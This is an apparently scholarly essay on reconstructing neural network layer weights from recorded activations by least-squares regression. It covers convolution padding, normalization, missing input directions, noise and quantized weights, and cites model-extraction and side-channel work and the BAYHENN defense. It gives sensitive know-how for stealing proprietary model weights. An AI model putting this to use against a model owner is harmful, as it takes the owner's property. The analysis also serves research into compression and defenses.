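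Padding adds rows that contain zeros. If the layer pads the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with a zero at each end, there are two more patches, (0, 1) and (4, 0). The first gives 1 under both sets of weights. The second gives 14 under the true weights and 9 under the false ones, so this one equation rules out the false weights. In an image, a 3 by 3 corner patch has five zeros among its nine entries and an edge patch has three, so each of these rows involves only part of the kernel.

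Border rows also cause errors if the observer gets the padding wrong. Grosse and Martens needed the average products between patch entries for a training method, and they first treated every position as if it had a full patch. The results were very inaccurate, especially in higher layers, where the kernel is nearly as large as the grid. An observer unsure of the padding can leave out the border and lose little data when the map is large. A 56 by 56 map keeps 2,916 of its 3,136 positions, while a 14 by 14 map loses more than a quarter.

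### Unknown kernel size, stride and padding

The observer may know the sizes of a layer's input and output but not its kernel size, stride or padding. The size formula rules out most combinations of these settings but usually leaves more than one. A layer that turns 56 by 56 into 28 by 28 could have stride 2 with a kernel of size 1 and no padding, size 3 and padding 1, or size 5 and padding 2. The same reduction could also come from a layer with stride 1 followed by pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average.

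Inferring architectures from side channels leads to the same ambiguity. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) recovers layer sizes from the way a program uses the processor's shared cache, but it cannot distinguish a larger stride from pooling because both shrink the grid equally. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) tries six combinations of padding and stride on one layer of LeNet, a small network. Two fit the known sizes. One is LeNet's real design, which has no padding and stride 1 after 2 by 2 pooling. The other has padding 2, stride 3 and no pooling.

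Activation pairs can resolve this, because a candidate has to match the output values as well as the sizes. For each remaining candidate, the observer builds the patch matrix, solves the regression and checks the residual, which is the difference between the observed and fitted outputs. The residual is zero up to rounding if the candidate is right. If it reads the wrong positions, the outputs are generally not a linear function of its patches, so a clear residual remains.

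As with a linear layer, a zero residual is evidence only when there are more independent equations than unknowns. A 7 by 7 kernel over 64 channels has 3,137 unknowns, one more than the number of equations from a 56 by 56 map, so the kernel can fit almost any outputs.

A kernel that is too large also gives a zero residual if it contains the true one. If the true kernel is 3 by 3 with padding 1, a 5 by 5 candidate with padding 2 fits perfectly, and its outer ring of weights comes out as zero. The observer should therefore take the smallest kernel that fits. The positions of the zeros can also reveal dilation, since a 3 by 3 kernel with dilation 2 appears as a 5 by 5 kernel with nonzero weights only in every other row and column. Fitting a larger kernel takes more data. With stride 2, the 56 by 56 map gives only 784 equations per image, so the 1,601 unknowns of a 5 by 5 kernel need at least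 three images.

Pooling after the convolution is usually detectable in the same way. Maximum pooling is nonlinear, so no kernel fits the outputs. Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks is linear, and if no ReLU comes before it, a 3 by 3 convolution followed by this pooling is identical to a single 4 by 4 convolution with stride 2. The regression then finds the 4 by 4 kernel.

Two recent papers infer the kernel size without each layer's activations. They use critical points, which are inputs where the slope of the network's output changes because a ReLU or a pooling step switches. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) tries a range of kernel widths and heights at each critical point, keeps the sizes consistent with it, and intersects the resulting sets until one size remains. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026)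 recovers both the kernel size and the stride, using only interior positions so that padding cannot distort the result. An observer with activation pairs can take the same precaution by fitting the kernel on interior rows first, then using the border rows to test the padding.

### Batch normalization

Many image networks apply batch normalization after each convolution. In training, this step rescales each channel using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. At inference, it uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β, so an output y becomes γ(y - μ)/σ + β.

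Since y = w·x + b, the result is another convolution, with weights (γ/σ)w and bias γ(b - μ)/σ + β. In the one-dimensional example, a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.5 turn the kernel (3, -1) with bias 2 into the kernel (1.5, -0.5) with bias -0.5.

An observer who sees the input of the convolution and the output of the normalization can determine only these merged weights, because doubling w, b, μ and σ together leaves the output unchanged. The merged weights are enough to run the network, but they are not the weights stored in the owner's file. If the observer also sees the values between the convolution and the normalization, a second regression gives the ratio γ/σ and the combined shift for each channel, but not the four constants separately.

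### Least squares on trained networks

Researchers who compress networks have solved this regression on real activations for years. In channel pruning, they remove some of a layer's input channels to save computation, then refit the remaining weights by least squares to keep the output as close as possible to the original.

He, Zhang and Sun (2017), in *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks*, did this for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a version of Xception, all trained on ImageNet. They first merged batch normalization into the convolution weights, which left the outputs unchanged. They then sampled 10 positions from each of 5,000 images, giving 50,000 equations per output channel, and found this was enough. Sixteen complete 56 by 56 maps would supply about as many equations, but from far fewer images. The whole procedure took several minutes for VGG16 on a server CPU.

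When He and colleagues halved VGG16's computation, its top-5 error (the share of images whose true label is not among the model's five best guesses) rose by 2.7 percentage points before any retraining. At a quarter of the computation, the error rose by 7.9 points, and a short retraining reduced this to 1.0. For the Xception network at half the computation, the error rose by 2.9 points before retraining, while an earlier method that removed filters by the size of their weights, without refitting, left the network wrong on every image. Refitting does not account for all of that gap, because He and colleagues also chose the channels differently, and their tests showed that this choice matters a great deal.

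*ThiNet*, another pruning method from the same year, uses ordinary least squares to fit one scaling factor for each remaining channel, which takes much less data than refitting every weight.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression*, also reduced the number of unknowns. They added a 1 by 1 convolution at the end of each block of the compressed network, before the nonlinear function, and fitted it by least squares so that the block's output matched the original network's. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so they could then merge the added layer into the convolution before it without adding computation. Pruning had reduced VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 92.66% to 47.90%. Their method restored it to 90.17% with 100 unlabeled images and 3.7 seconds of computation, while conventional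 retraining on all 50,000 labeled images took about half an hour and reached 91.53%. With 100 images from a different data set, with classes the network had never seen, accuracy recovered to 90.15%, so the images did not have to come from the network's own task.

These results show that the regression is practical on trained networks with modest amounts of data, but neither group was trying to recover the original weights. Once a channel is removed, no choice of the remaining weights reproduces the outputs exactly, so the regression gives only a best approximation. If all the channels are kept and the patches are varied enough, the same regression returns the original weights.

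Newer work has extended both methods. *GRAIL* (2026) describes the 2017 channel pruning method as closely related work that repairs one layer at a time and needs repeated rounds of pruning and refitting. *GRAIL* instead applies a single linear reconstruction, without training, to both vision and language models. *CORP* (2026) predicts a layer's removed inputs from the ones it keeps, including a constant term, and folds the prediction into the remaining weights and bias. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) does something similar for convolutions, without the constant, and then recomputes the batch normalization statistics. These last two methods use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

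The ridge penalty is meant to prevent overfitting when data is scarce. According to *COEC* (2026), refitting a pruned language model by least squares can overfit a small calibration set and gives unstable results across models. This happens because the remaining inputs cannot fully explain the outputs being fitted. An intact layer with clean activations has an exact solution, so the penalty would only pull the recovered weights away from the true ones.

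## When the observed inputs do not span the input space

When the columns of A are linearly dependent, the true weights and biases still solve Y = AP, but so do infinitely many others. Any two solutions differ by a matrix N with AN = 0, so the full set is

P = A^+ Y + N, for every N with AN = 0.

Each column of N holds a change v to one output unit's weights and a change c to its bias, with v·x + c = 0 for every observed input x. If A has rank r, its null space (the vectors that A sends to zero) has d + 1 - r dimensions, so the data leave m(d + 1 - r) parameters free in a layer with m outputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that the solution with the smallest norm, A^+ Y, is unique. *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) notes that finding all the solutions takes both a generalized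 inverse, such as A^+, and a basis of the null space.

With noise-free data, the minimum-norm solution equals the true parameters minus their component in the null space. The recovered layer therefore matches the original on directions spanned by the data and maps directions orthogonal to them to zero.

Suppose again that the layer has weights (2, -1) and bias 3, but that every observed input lies on the line x1 = x2. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give 3, 4 and 5. The first pair gives b = 3, and the other two then both reduce to w1 + w2 = 1. The solutions are the weights (0.5 + t, 0.5 - t) for any number t, always with bias 3. The minimum-norm solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the true weights have t = 1.5. Every solution gives 6 at (3, 3), but at (1, 0) the minimum-norm solution gives 3.5 and the true layer gives 5. More pairs from the line would not rule out any of these solutions, but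 adding the pair at (1, 0) would determine both weights.

### Which predictions are safe

All the solutions give the same output for a new input x if x is a weighted sum of observed inputs with weights that add up to 1. That output is the same weighted sum of the observed outputs. In the example, (3, 3) is twice (2, 2) minus (1, 1), so its output is 2 × 5 - 4 = 6. The weights can be negative or large, so the observer can predict the output for any input on the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2), however far it is from the observed inputs. If the observer also knows the bias, they can predict the output for any weighted sum of observed inputs, whatever the weights add up to.

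For every other input x, the data do not constrain the output. Let q be the part of the vector (x, 1) that is orthogonal to every row of A. Adding t times q to a unit's weights and bias leaves all the observed outputs unchanged and changes the unit's output at x by t|q|^2. Since t can be any number, so can the unit's output at x. The recovered layer is therefore guaranteed to be correct on a new input exactly when q is zero, which the observer can check from the inputs alone.

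### Why activations miss some directions

One possible cause is that the observer's data is not varied enough. If every image has a black border, the border pixels are always zero and their weights appear in no equation. Recording images without the border would fix this. The other causes lie in the network itself, and some remain however much data the observer collects.

If a unit in the previous layer never becomes positive, its ReLU always outputs zero, so one column of A is zero and the data do not determine any of that unit's outgoing weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), which attacks ReLU networks through their final outputs, units with zero output likewise contribute nothing to the equations for the next layer. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) defines a unit as dead if its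 probability of being active under a given distribution of inputs is below a chosen threshold.

How common dead units are depends on the model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of units never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. The paper leaves open whether those units can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in that text. In the second case, inputs containing those patterns would supply the missing equations. Newer models often replace ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that is zero at only one point. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggested SiLU as the reason, while Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B had more in their early layers.

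Training choices can reintroduce dead units. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalizes activations during training so that most are zero and the model runs faster. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the feedforward units were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. In a 3,072-to-768 layer like GPT-2's, 30% dead inputs would leave about 708,000 of the 2.36 million parameters undetermined.

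In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found dead units, mostly in early layers, in open-weight models trained with Muon, a widely used training algorithm. They argue that Muon can give some units persistently tiny updates, so that those units stop contributing. "Dead" has a looser meaning here, based on how little a unit learns during training. In a network with SiLU, these units would usually output small numbers instead of exact zeros, and an observer with precise enough data could still use those outputs.

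A narrower linear layer upstream keeps the observed inputs from spanning the input space, however much data is collected. Suppose a 1 by 1 convolution widens 16 channels to 64 and feeds a 3 by 3 convolution with no nonlinear function between them. The 64 values at each position are then fixed linear combinations of 16 numbers, up to a constant. A 3 by 3 patch of the wider map has 576 entries but depends on only 9 × 16 = 144 numbers, so the patches vary in at most 144 directions. With the bias, each output channel of the second convolution has 577 unknowns and at most 145 independent equations, which leaves at least 432 parameters undetermined. A ReLU between the two layers removes this limit, unless every unit stays positive on the observed data, in which case the ReLU does nothing.

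### Normalization and the bias

Layer normalization restricts GPT-2's 768-entry inputs to 767 dimensions. It subtracts the mean from each vector, which projects the vector onto the hyperplane where the entries sum to zero, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains. It then scales the result to a length of √d, which removes no further dimensions because points on a sphere still span all the directions of the space around it. Most versions then multiply each entry by a learned gain α_i and add a learned shift β_i. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that the gains stretch and so tilt the hyperplane, but the outputs stay within d - 1 dimensions.

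If none of LayerNorm's gains α_i is zero, every output x satisfies Σ(x_i - β_i)/α_i = 0, where β_i are its offsets. Adding t/α_i to each weight w_i of the next layer therefore changes w·x by the constant t Σ β_i/α_i, which can be subtracted from that layer's bias to leave its output unchanged. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama and many later models, scales without subtracting the mean, so it does not create this ambiguity.

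Layer normalization over two entries, with gains of 1 and shifts of 2, can return only (1, 3) and (3, 1), whose entries sum to 4. A layer with weights (2, -1) and bias 3 maps these to 2 and 8, and so does a layer with weights (3, 0) and bias -1. The second layer's weights are each 1 larger and its bias is 4 smaller, and these changes cancel when the entries sum to 4.

### A model with 1,792 free weights

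*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives an example. The toy model has vectors of width 64, but its inputs x lie in an 8-dimensional subspace. A hidden layer multiplies x by a 32 by 64 matrix W1, applies tanh, multiplies by a second matrix W2, adds x back and normalizes the result. The output depends on W1 only through its action on the 8-dimensional subspace. Each of the 32 rows of W1 can therefore change in the other 56 directions without affecting the output, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 degrees of freedom undetermined. Khilar made a large change to W1 in those directions (the root of the summed squares of the changes was about 42), and the model's outputs stayed the same to about 10^-14.

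Khilar's observer sees only the outputs of the whole model, which adds other ambiguities. Two extra hidden units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other, so a hidden layer of width 34 can be indistinguishable from one of width 32. An observer with activation pairs for W1 itself would know the width, because it is the length of the output vector. Eight independent pairs would also determine 256 of the weights, but the other 1,792 would remain free however many more pairs were observed.

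Khilar acknowledges that the mathematics of this example is classical, and leaves open an impossibility theorem for realistic architectures. The 8-dimensional input is an assumption of the toy model. The fraction of free weights, 87.5%, depends only on how far the dimension of the inputs falls below the full width, so we can infer little from it about a real transformer until someone measures that gap. Khilar also shows that when activations are confined to a subspace, an attack on the last layer returns the dimension of the subspace instead of the full width. This would account for an earlier attack that found a width of 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768.

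### How many dimensions transformer activations fill

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent measurement in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each of several places in a model, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, they studied the outputs of attention (which combines information from different tokens), the outputs of the feedforward layers, and the residual stream (the running sum of the results from every part of the model).

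Their main measure is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It equals the ordinary rank when all the singular values are equal and falls as they become more uneven. It was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream had effective ranks of 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634 after layers 7, 15 and 23, while the attention outputs of those layers had 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654.

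Their results for the middle layers of other models vary more than the headline figures suggest.

| Model (width) | Text | Attention output | Feedforward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | mostly English, mixed | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160m (768) | mostly English, mixed | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8b (2,560) | mostly English, mixed | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B (2,560) | mostly English, mixed | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
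| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | code from GitHub | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | Chinese | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |

The residual stream of Qwen3-4B had an effective rank of 39% of its width. In Qwen3-8B, switching from code to Chinese text raised the effective rank from 2,000 to 3,140.

These numbers don't mean that half of the directions are missing. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has an effective rank of only 1.36, but its rank is 2, so two unknown weights can be recovered from it exactly. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank instead, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared. For the same matrix it is 1.01. The paper found low stable ranks for attention activations in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and chose this measure because the exact rank is very sensitive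 to small perturbations. This is sensible for compressing activations, since dropping a direction with a small singular value changes them little. An observer solving for weights needs those directions too, because each one provides an equation.

Wang and colleagues also report a count that is more useful for recovery. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every singular value of the residual stream and of the feedforward outputs was more than 1% of the largest, so no directions are missing there and the condition number is below 100. For the attention outputs, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded that threshold. This shortfall matters less because the model adds the attention outputs to the residual stream before any other weight matrix multiplies them. The inputs that matter for recovery are the normalized residual stream, the feedforward layer's hidden units and the combined outputs of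 the attention heads. Normalization rescales each vector separately, so the singular values of the inputs to the next layer will differ somewhat from those measured.

Studies of intrinsic dimension report far smaller numbers. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface that contains the data. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values from 5 to 38 in models with hidden widths from 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, at a value orders of magnitude below the width. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) objects that a model with a finite vocabulary can reach only countably many activation vectors, and such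 a set has dimension zero.

A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent a linear regression from recovering a layer. A circle is one-dimensional, but the outputs at three points on it determine a layer with two inputs and a bias. In the running example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, 0) give 5, 2 and 1, so b = 3, w1 = 2 and w2 = -1. In Khilar's toy model, the vectors that leave the hidden layer have an intrinsic dimension of about 8 but span 40 dimensions, because the tanh bends the 8-dimensional set into new directions. Nonlinear functions between layers thus make the next layer easier to recover.

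### Missing directions and weak ones

If the inputs have only a small component in some direction, that weak direction still helps determine the weights, but the result is sensitive to errors in the data. With the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4.1) from the earlier example, exact outputs gave the right weights, but a one per cent error in one output made them badly wrong. More accurate data would fix this, but would not help if the inputs had no component in that direction. An observer with rough data may still prefer to discard a weak direction and accept the minimum-norm answer.

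Research on model editing shows how much depends on the threshold for treating a weakly observed input direction as missing. Editing changes a stored fact by adjusting a weight matrix, and the editor wants all other outputs to stay the same. *AlphaEdit* (2024) therefore confines the change to the null space of activations recorded from ordinary text. Weight changes there don't affect the outputs for the recorded activations, which is also why an observer can't determine the weights uniquely. *LOKI* (2026) notes that these methods typically record 100,000 activations, and that the resulting matrix may have full rank, which leaves no null space to use. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating singular values below a threshold as zero.

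*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured the consequences on Llama3-8B over 2,000 successive edits. The outputs for the recorded activations changed, whereas a true null space would have kept them fixed. The error grew with the number of edits, often past that of MEMIT, an older method without the null-space constraint. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceed the usual threshold. Almost the whole space therefore counts as null, and turning the constraint off made little difference to the edits. An observer who applied that threshold while recovering the layer would discard nearly all of its weights.

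Collecting more data often shows whether a direction is missing because the architecture rules it out or because the data is too narrow. If the architecture rules it out, its singular value stays at the level of rounding error however much data is recorded. If the data is too narrow, the singular value jumps when different material is added. For example, a unit that responds only to one programming language would cause a jump once the data includes that language. A weak direction's singular value stays a small, steady fraction of the largest one.

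### When the gap matters

If the copy will only process inputs like those observed, the gap has no effect, because all the solutions agree on such inputs and the minimum-norm solution works as well as the true weights. Gaps that the architecture causes are harmless on any data, since no input to the network can produce a vector in the missing direction. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) defines two networks as functionally equivalent on a stated set of inputs, up to a permitted error and a permitted share of exceptions. The paper attacks ReLU networks through their final outputs, where rank-deficient systems had given wrong weights in deeper layers. With a way to raise the rank and other fixes, the attack copied networks with eight hidden layers of eight units to within a relative error of 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

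Directions missing from the observed inputs can matter little until the copy is used on different data. An observer who records a language model only while it writes code may leave the directions that matter for Chinese undetermined, or nearly so. The minimum-norm copy sets the weights in those directions to zero, although the owner's training gave them other values. Zero would be a fair guess only for directions that were also absent from the owner's training data. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a weighted sum of that step's inputs, so the weights in those directions keep their random starting values unless weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all weights, pulls them toward zero. In two-layer linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that only the solutions with the smallest weights remove every response to unobserved and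 irrelevant input directions. Other solutions that fit equally well can keep such responses.

Further fine-tuning can expose the gap even when the data stay the same. Training passes an error signal back through each layer by multiplying it by the transposed weights. In the running example, the signal for raising the output would push x1 up and x2 down through the true layer, in the ratio 2 to -1, but would push both up equally through the minimum-norm copy. The two networks may therefore give different outputs after the first training step, although their outputs were identical before it. Fine-tuning can also expose an architectural gap. If the 1 by 1 convolution that widens 16 channels to 64 is retrained in the copy, its outputs can move out of the old 144 directions into directions where the copy's weights are arbitrary.

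If the observed inputs miss even one direction, the stored weights cannot be recovered exactly, and the errors usually affect more than a few weights. In the line example, one direction is missing and both recovered weights are wrong. In GPT-2's 768-to-3,072 layers, normalization leaves one number undetermined for each output unit, and that number shifts all 768 of the unit's weights. A recovered layer can therefore match the original on every input the model can produce even though almost all of its weights differ from the stored ones.

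## Noise, rounding and finite precision

Even when the observed inputs span the whole input space, the recorded outputs are rarely perfect. Devices round their results, measurements add noise, and an owner may add noise on purpose, for example to a language model's logits. Write the recorded outputs as Y = AP + E, where E holds the errors. The least-squares answer is then

A^+ Y = P + A^+ E,

so it misses the true parameters by A^+ E. Suppose the errors are independent of the inputs and of each other, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The answer is then right on average, and the errors in each output unit's weights and bias have the covariance matrix

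σ² (A^T A)^-1.

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual errors.

In the small example with weights (2, -1) and bias 3, the output for (0, 0) gives the bias, and subtracting it from the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the weights. With σ = 0.1, the bias is typically wrong by 0.1 and each weight by 0.14. If the observer records each input 100 times with fresh noise, A^T A becomes 100 times larger and the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.014. In general, the error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

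The error also depends on direction. Along a direction with singular value s, its standard deviation is σ/s. If the inputs vary a tenth as much in one direction as in another, the observer needs 100 times as many pairs to measure the weights equally well in the first direction. With the earlier inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4.1), whose smallest singular value is about 0.02, an output error can cause a weight error about 50 times as large.

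The error in a single weight depends on how well the other inputs predict the input it multiplies. If they predict 90% of that input's variance, the weight's error variance is ten times what it would be with unrelated inputs.

### Dropping or shrinking weak directions

An observer with noisy data can reduce the effect of noise by deliberately giving up accuracy in weak directions. The singular value decomposition of A is A = USV^T, where the columns of V are the principal directions of the input space, the columns of U are the matching directions among the outputs, and S holds the singular values. The pseudoinverse divides the data's component along each direction by its singular value s, which amplifies noise when s is small. Truncated singular value decomposition sets the component to zero when s is below a chosen threshold. Ridge regression multiplies each component of the least-squares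 answer by s²/(s² + λ), where λ sets the penalty on large weights. This barely changes strong directions and shrinks weak ones almost to zero.

In the earlier example, with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4.1) and recorded outputs 5 and 10.1, plain least squares returns the weights (3, 1). Truncation to the stronger direction returns about (0.98, 1.99), and ridge regression with λ = 0.01 returns about (1.05, 1.95). If the true weights are (1, 2) and the second output should have been 10.2, truncation and ridge regression remove most of the error in the weights. But if the true weights are (3, 1), the recorded outputs are exact, plain least squares is right, and the other two methods are badly wrong. The two input-output pairs are not enough to tell which case holds.

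Dropping a direction therefore helps only if the true weights' component along it is smaller than the noise error σ/s. The observer does not know that component but may know how large trained weights usually are. If the components have mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the ridge penalty with the smallest expected error is λ = σ²/τ², which is 0.01 for σ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. For 1,700 observations of 768 independent unit-variance inputs, the smallest squared singular value is roughly 180, so this penalty changes the answer by less than one part in 10,000. Ridge regression and truncation change the answer much only when the data are poorly conditioned, as with the nearly identical activations for which Li and colleagues chose a truncation threshold by trial. Neither method suits an observer who wants the exact stored weights, because changing the answer along one direction shifts nearly every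 weight.

### Errors in the recorded inputs

Errors in the inputs, by contrast, bias the least-squares estimate no matter how much data the observer collects. Suppose a layer computes y = 2x, and the true inputs are -1, -1, 1 and 1. The outputs are exact, but the observer records the inputs as -1.1, -0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 8/4.04 = 1.98. A million more sets with the same errors would still give 1.98. The estimate is too small because the input errors increase the sum of squares but add nothing on average to the sum of products.

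With independent noise of variance δ² on inputs of variance v, least squares converges to the true weight multiplied by v/(v + δ²). A noise variance of 0.01 shrinks the weight by about 1% when the inputs have unit variance. The shrinkage is much larger in directions where the inputs vary little. For example, it is 50% where the input variance is also 0.01.

An observer who knows δ² can correct the shrinkage by subtracting nδ² from each diagonal entry of A^T A that belongs to a weight, then solving the normal equations. In the example, this replaces 4.04 with 4 and returns a slope of exactly 2. An observer who doesn't know δ² can record every input twice with independent noise, so that products between the two recordings average to the true sum of squares. If they know the ratio of input noise to output noise, they can use total least squares instead. Without any such information, no amount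 of data separates the shrinkage from the weights when the inputs and noise are Gaussian. Subtracting nδ² also makes the estimates noisier in weak directions, because it leaves a smaller number to divide by there.

Input errors matter only if the recorded numbers differ from those the layer multiplied. If the device rounds its activations to 16 bits and multiplies the rounded values, an observer who copies those values has the exact inputs, but rounding them again when saving introduces errors.

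### How many digits survive

Floating-point formats store a fixed number of significant binary digits, so rounding causes an error proportional to the number's size. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, a standard 16-bit number has 11, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has 8. Bfloat16 is less precise than the standard 16-bit format but covers nearly the same range of sizes as 32-bit numbers.

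The condition number of A limits how much the solution magnifies these errors. Multiplying the largest relative rounding error by the condition number gives a rough upper limit on the relative error of the recovered weights.

| Format of the recorded data | Largest rounding error | Limit at condition number 100 | Limit at condition number 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 0.000006 | 0.0006 |
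| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 0.05 | no correct digits |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.4 | no correct digits |

32-bit data start with about seven decimal digits of precision. At a condition number of 100, the recovered weights keep about five of those digits, while standard 16-bit data leave about one and bfloat16 data may leave none. The residual stream in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B had a condition number below 100, so the middle column is a reasonable guide for such a model. The limit applies to the weight vector as a whole, and the smallest weights can lose all their digits first.

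These are worst cases, in which every rounding error pushes the answer the same way. In practice, rounding errors behave much like random noise, and extra pairs average them out. For example, a unit with 768 weights of root-mean-square size 0.1, fed independent unit-variance inputs, has outputs with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Rounding these outputs to bfloat16 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.004. With 1,700 pairs, the error in each weight is then about 0.00013, much smaller than the worst case in the table. The pairs have to come from different inputs, because repeating an input repeats its rounding error.

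The method of solving also affects accuracy. The normal equations use A^T A, whose condition number is the square of that of A. If A has a condition number of 10,000, solving them in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore lose every digit, even though the data are precise enough to recover three. The observer avoids this by computing in 64-bit arithmetic, whose largest rounding error is about 10^-16, or by decomposing A directly.

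Recovering 32-bit weights to the last bit is much harder than getting several digits right, and it is hardest for small weights. If the only error comes from rounding each output to 32 bits, the unit described above has output noise of about 6 × 10^-8. A weight near 0.1 must be estimated to within about 4 × 10^-9 to round correctly, which takes around 10,000 extra pairs for a margin of six standard deviations. Near 0.001, the 32-bit numbers are 64 times closer together, and the same margin takes about 40 million extra pairs. Summing 768 products in 32-bit arithmetic adds more rounding error, so more pairs are needed in practice.

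### Rounding to stored 8-bit weights

Weights stored at low precision are much easier to recover exactly. Many deployed models use quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values, often 256 values stored as 8-bit integers. An observer who knows the possible values can round each estimated weight to the nearest one. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap between neighboring values, the rounded weights equal the stored ones.

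Suppose the weights lie on a known grid of 256 values from -0.5 to 0.5. The step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so an estimate rounds correctly if its error is below 0.00196. Suppose also that the output noise has standard deviation 0.01 and the layer has 768 independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. With n input-output pairs, the standard deviation of each weight's error is close to 0.01/√(n - 769), because fitting the weights and the bias uses 769 pairs. For a margin of six standard deviations, this can be at most 0.00196/6, or about 0.00033, so n - 769 must be at least about 940 and the observer needs around 1,710 pairs.

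The margin has to be this wide because there are so many weights. A normally distributed error exceeds six standard deviations about twice in a billion cases, so the chance that even one of the 2,359,296 weights in a 768-to-3,072 layer rounds wrongly is below 1%. With 650 extra pairs, the margin is five standard deviations, and one or two weights would typically be wrong. With 416 extra pairs, the margin is four standard deviations, and about 170 weights would be wrong.

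With the minimum of 769 pairs, rounding fails almost everywhere because the inputs form a square random matrix, which usually has at least one very small singular value. On average, half of the estimates are off by more than 0.01, which is over two steps, and about one in 160 is off by more than 1.

Doubling the noise raises the number of extra pairs needed from 940 to about 3,750. Four-bit weights have a step 17 times as wide, so about 20 extra pairs would be ample.

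The example assumes that the noise is independent, has mean 0 and rarely takes extreme values, and that the observer records the inputs exactly. The 1% shrinkage from input noise would make every weight larger than about 0.2 round to the wrong value unless the observer corrected it first. The example also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, unlike real activations. If the other inputs predict 90% of an input's variance, that input's weights need about 9,400 extra pairs instead of 940.

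The observer must also know the grid's spacing, or step. Owners often give each output unit its own step, chosen from its largest weight. An observer can estimate the step from the recovered weights, which cluster around its multiples if the noise is small enough. Each weight is commonly the step times an integer between -127 and 127, in which case the step must be accurate to about 0.4% or the largest weights will round to the wrong integer. Biases usually have a much finer grid, so rounding seldom recovers them exactly. Once the weights are exact, averaging y - w·x estimates the bias, with an error of about 0.00024 in the example.

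### Noisy weights as a defense: BAYHENN

If noise makes recovery harder, a model's owner could add it deliberately. *BAYHENN* (Xie, Wu and Sun, 2019) is a secure inference system built on this idea. The server computes the linear layers on encrypted data and the client computes the nonlinear steps unencrypted, so the client sees the input and output of every linear layer. GELU-Net, an earlier system with the same arrangement, could defend against recovery only by limiting the number of queries from each client.

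BAYHENN has no query limit. The server trains a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution with a mean and a variance. For every query, the server draws several complete sets of weights from these distributions and runs the network with each one, and the client averages the final predictions. Each linear layer therefore returns a slightly random result. Xie and colleagues argued that a client trying to recover the weights would have to solve a noisy linear system, and that this is as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. They described that problem as proven to be NP-hard, but it is only known to be at least as hard as certain approximate problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Nobody has shown those to be NP-hard at the accuracy involved.

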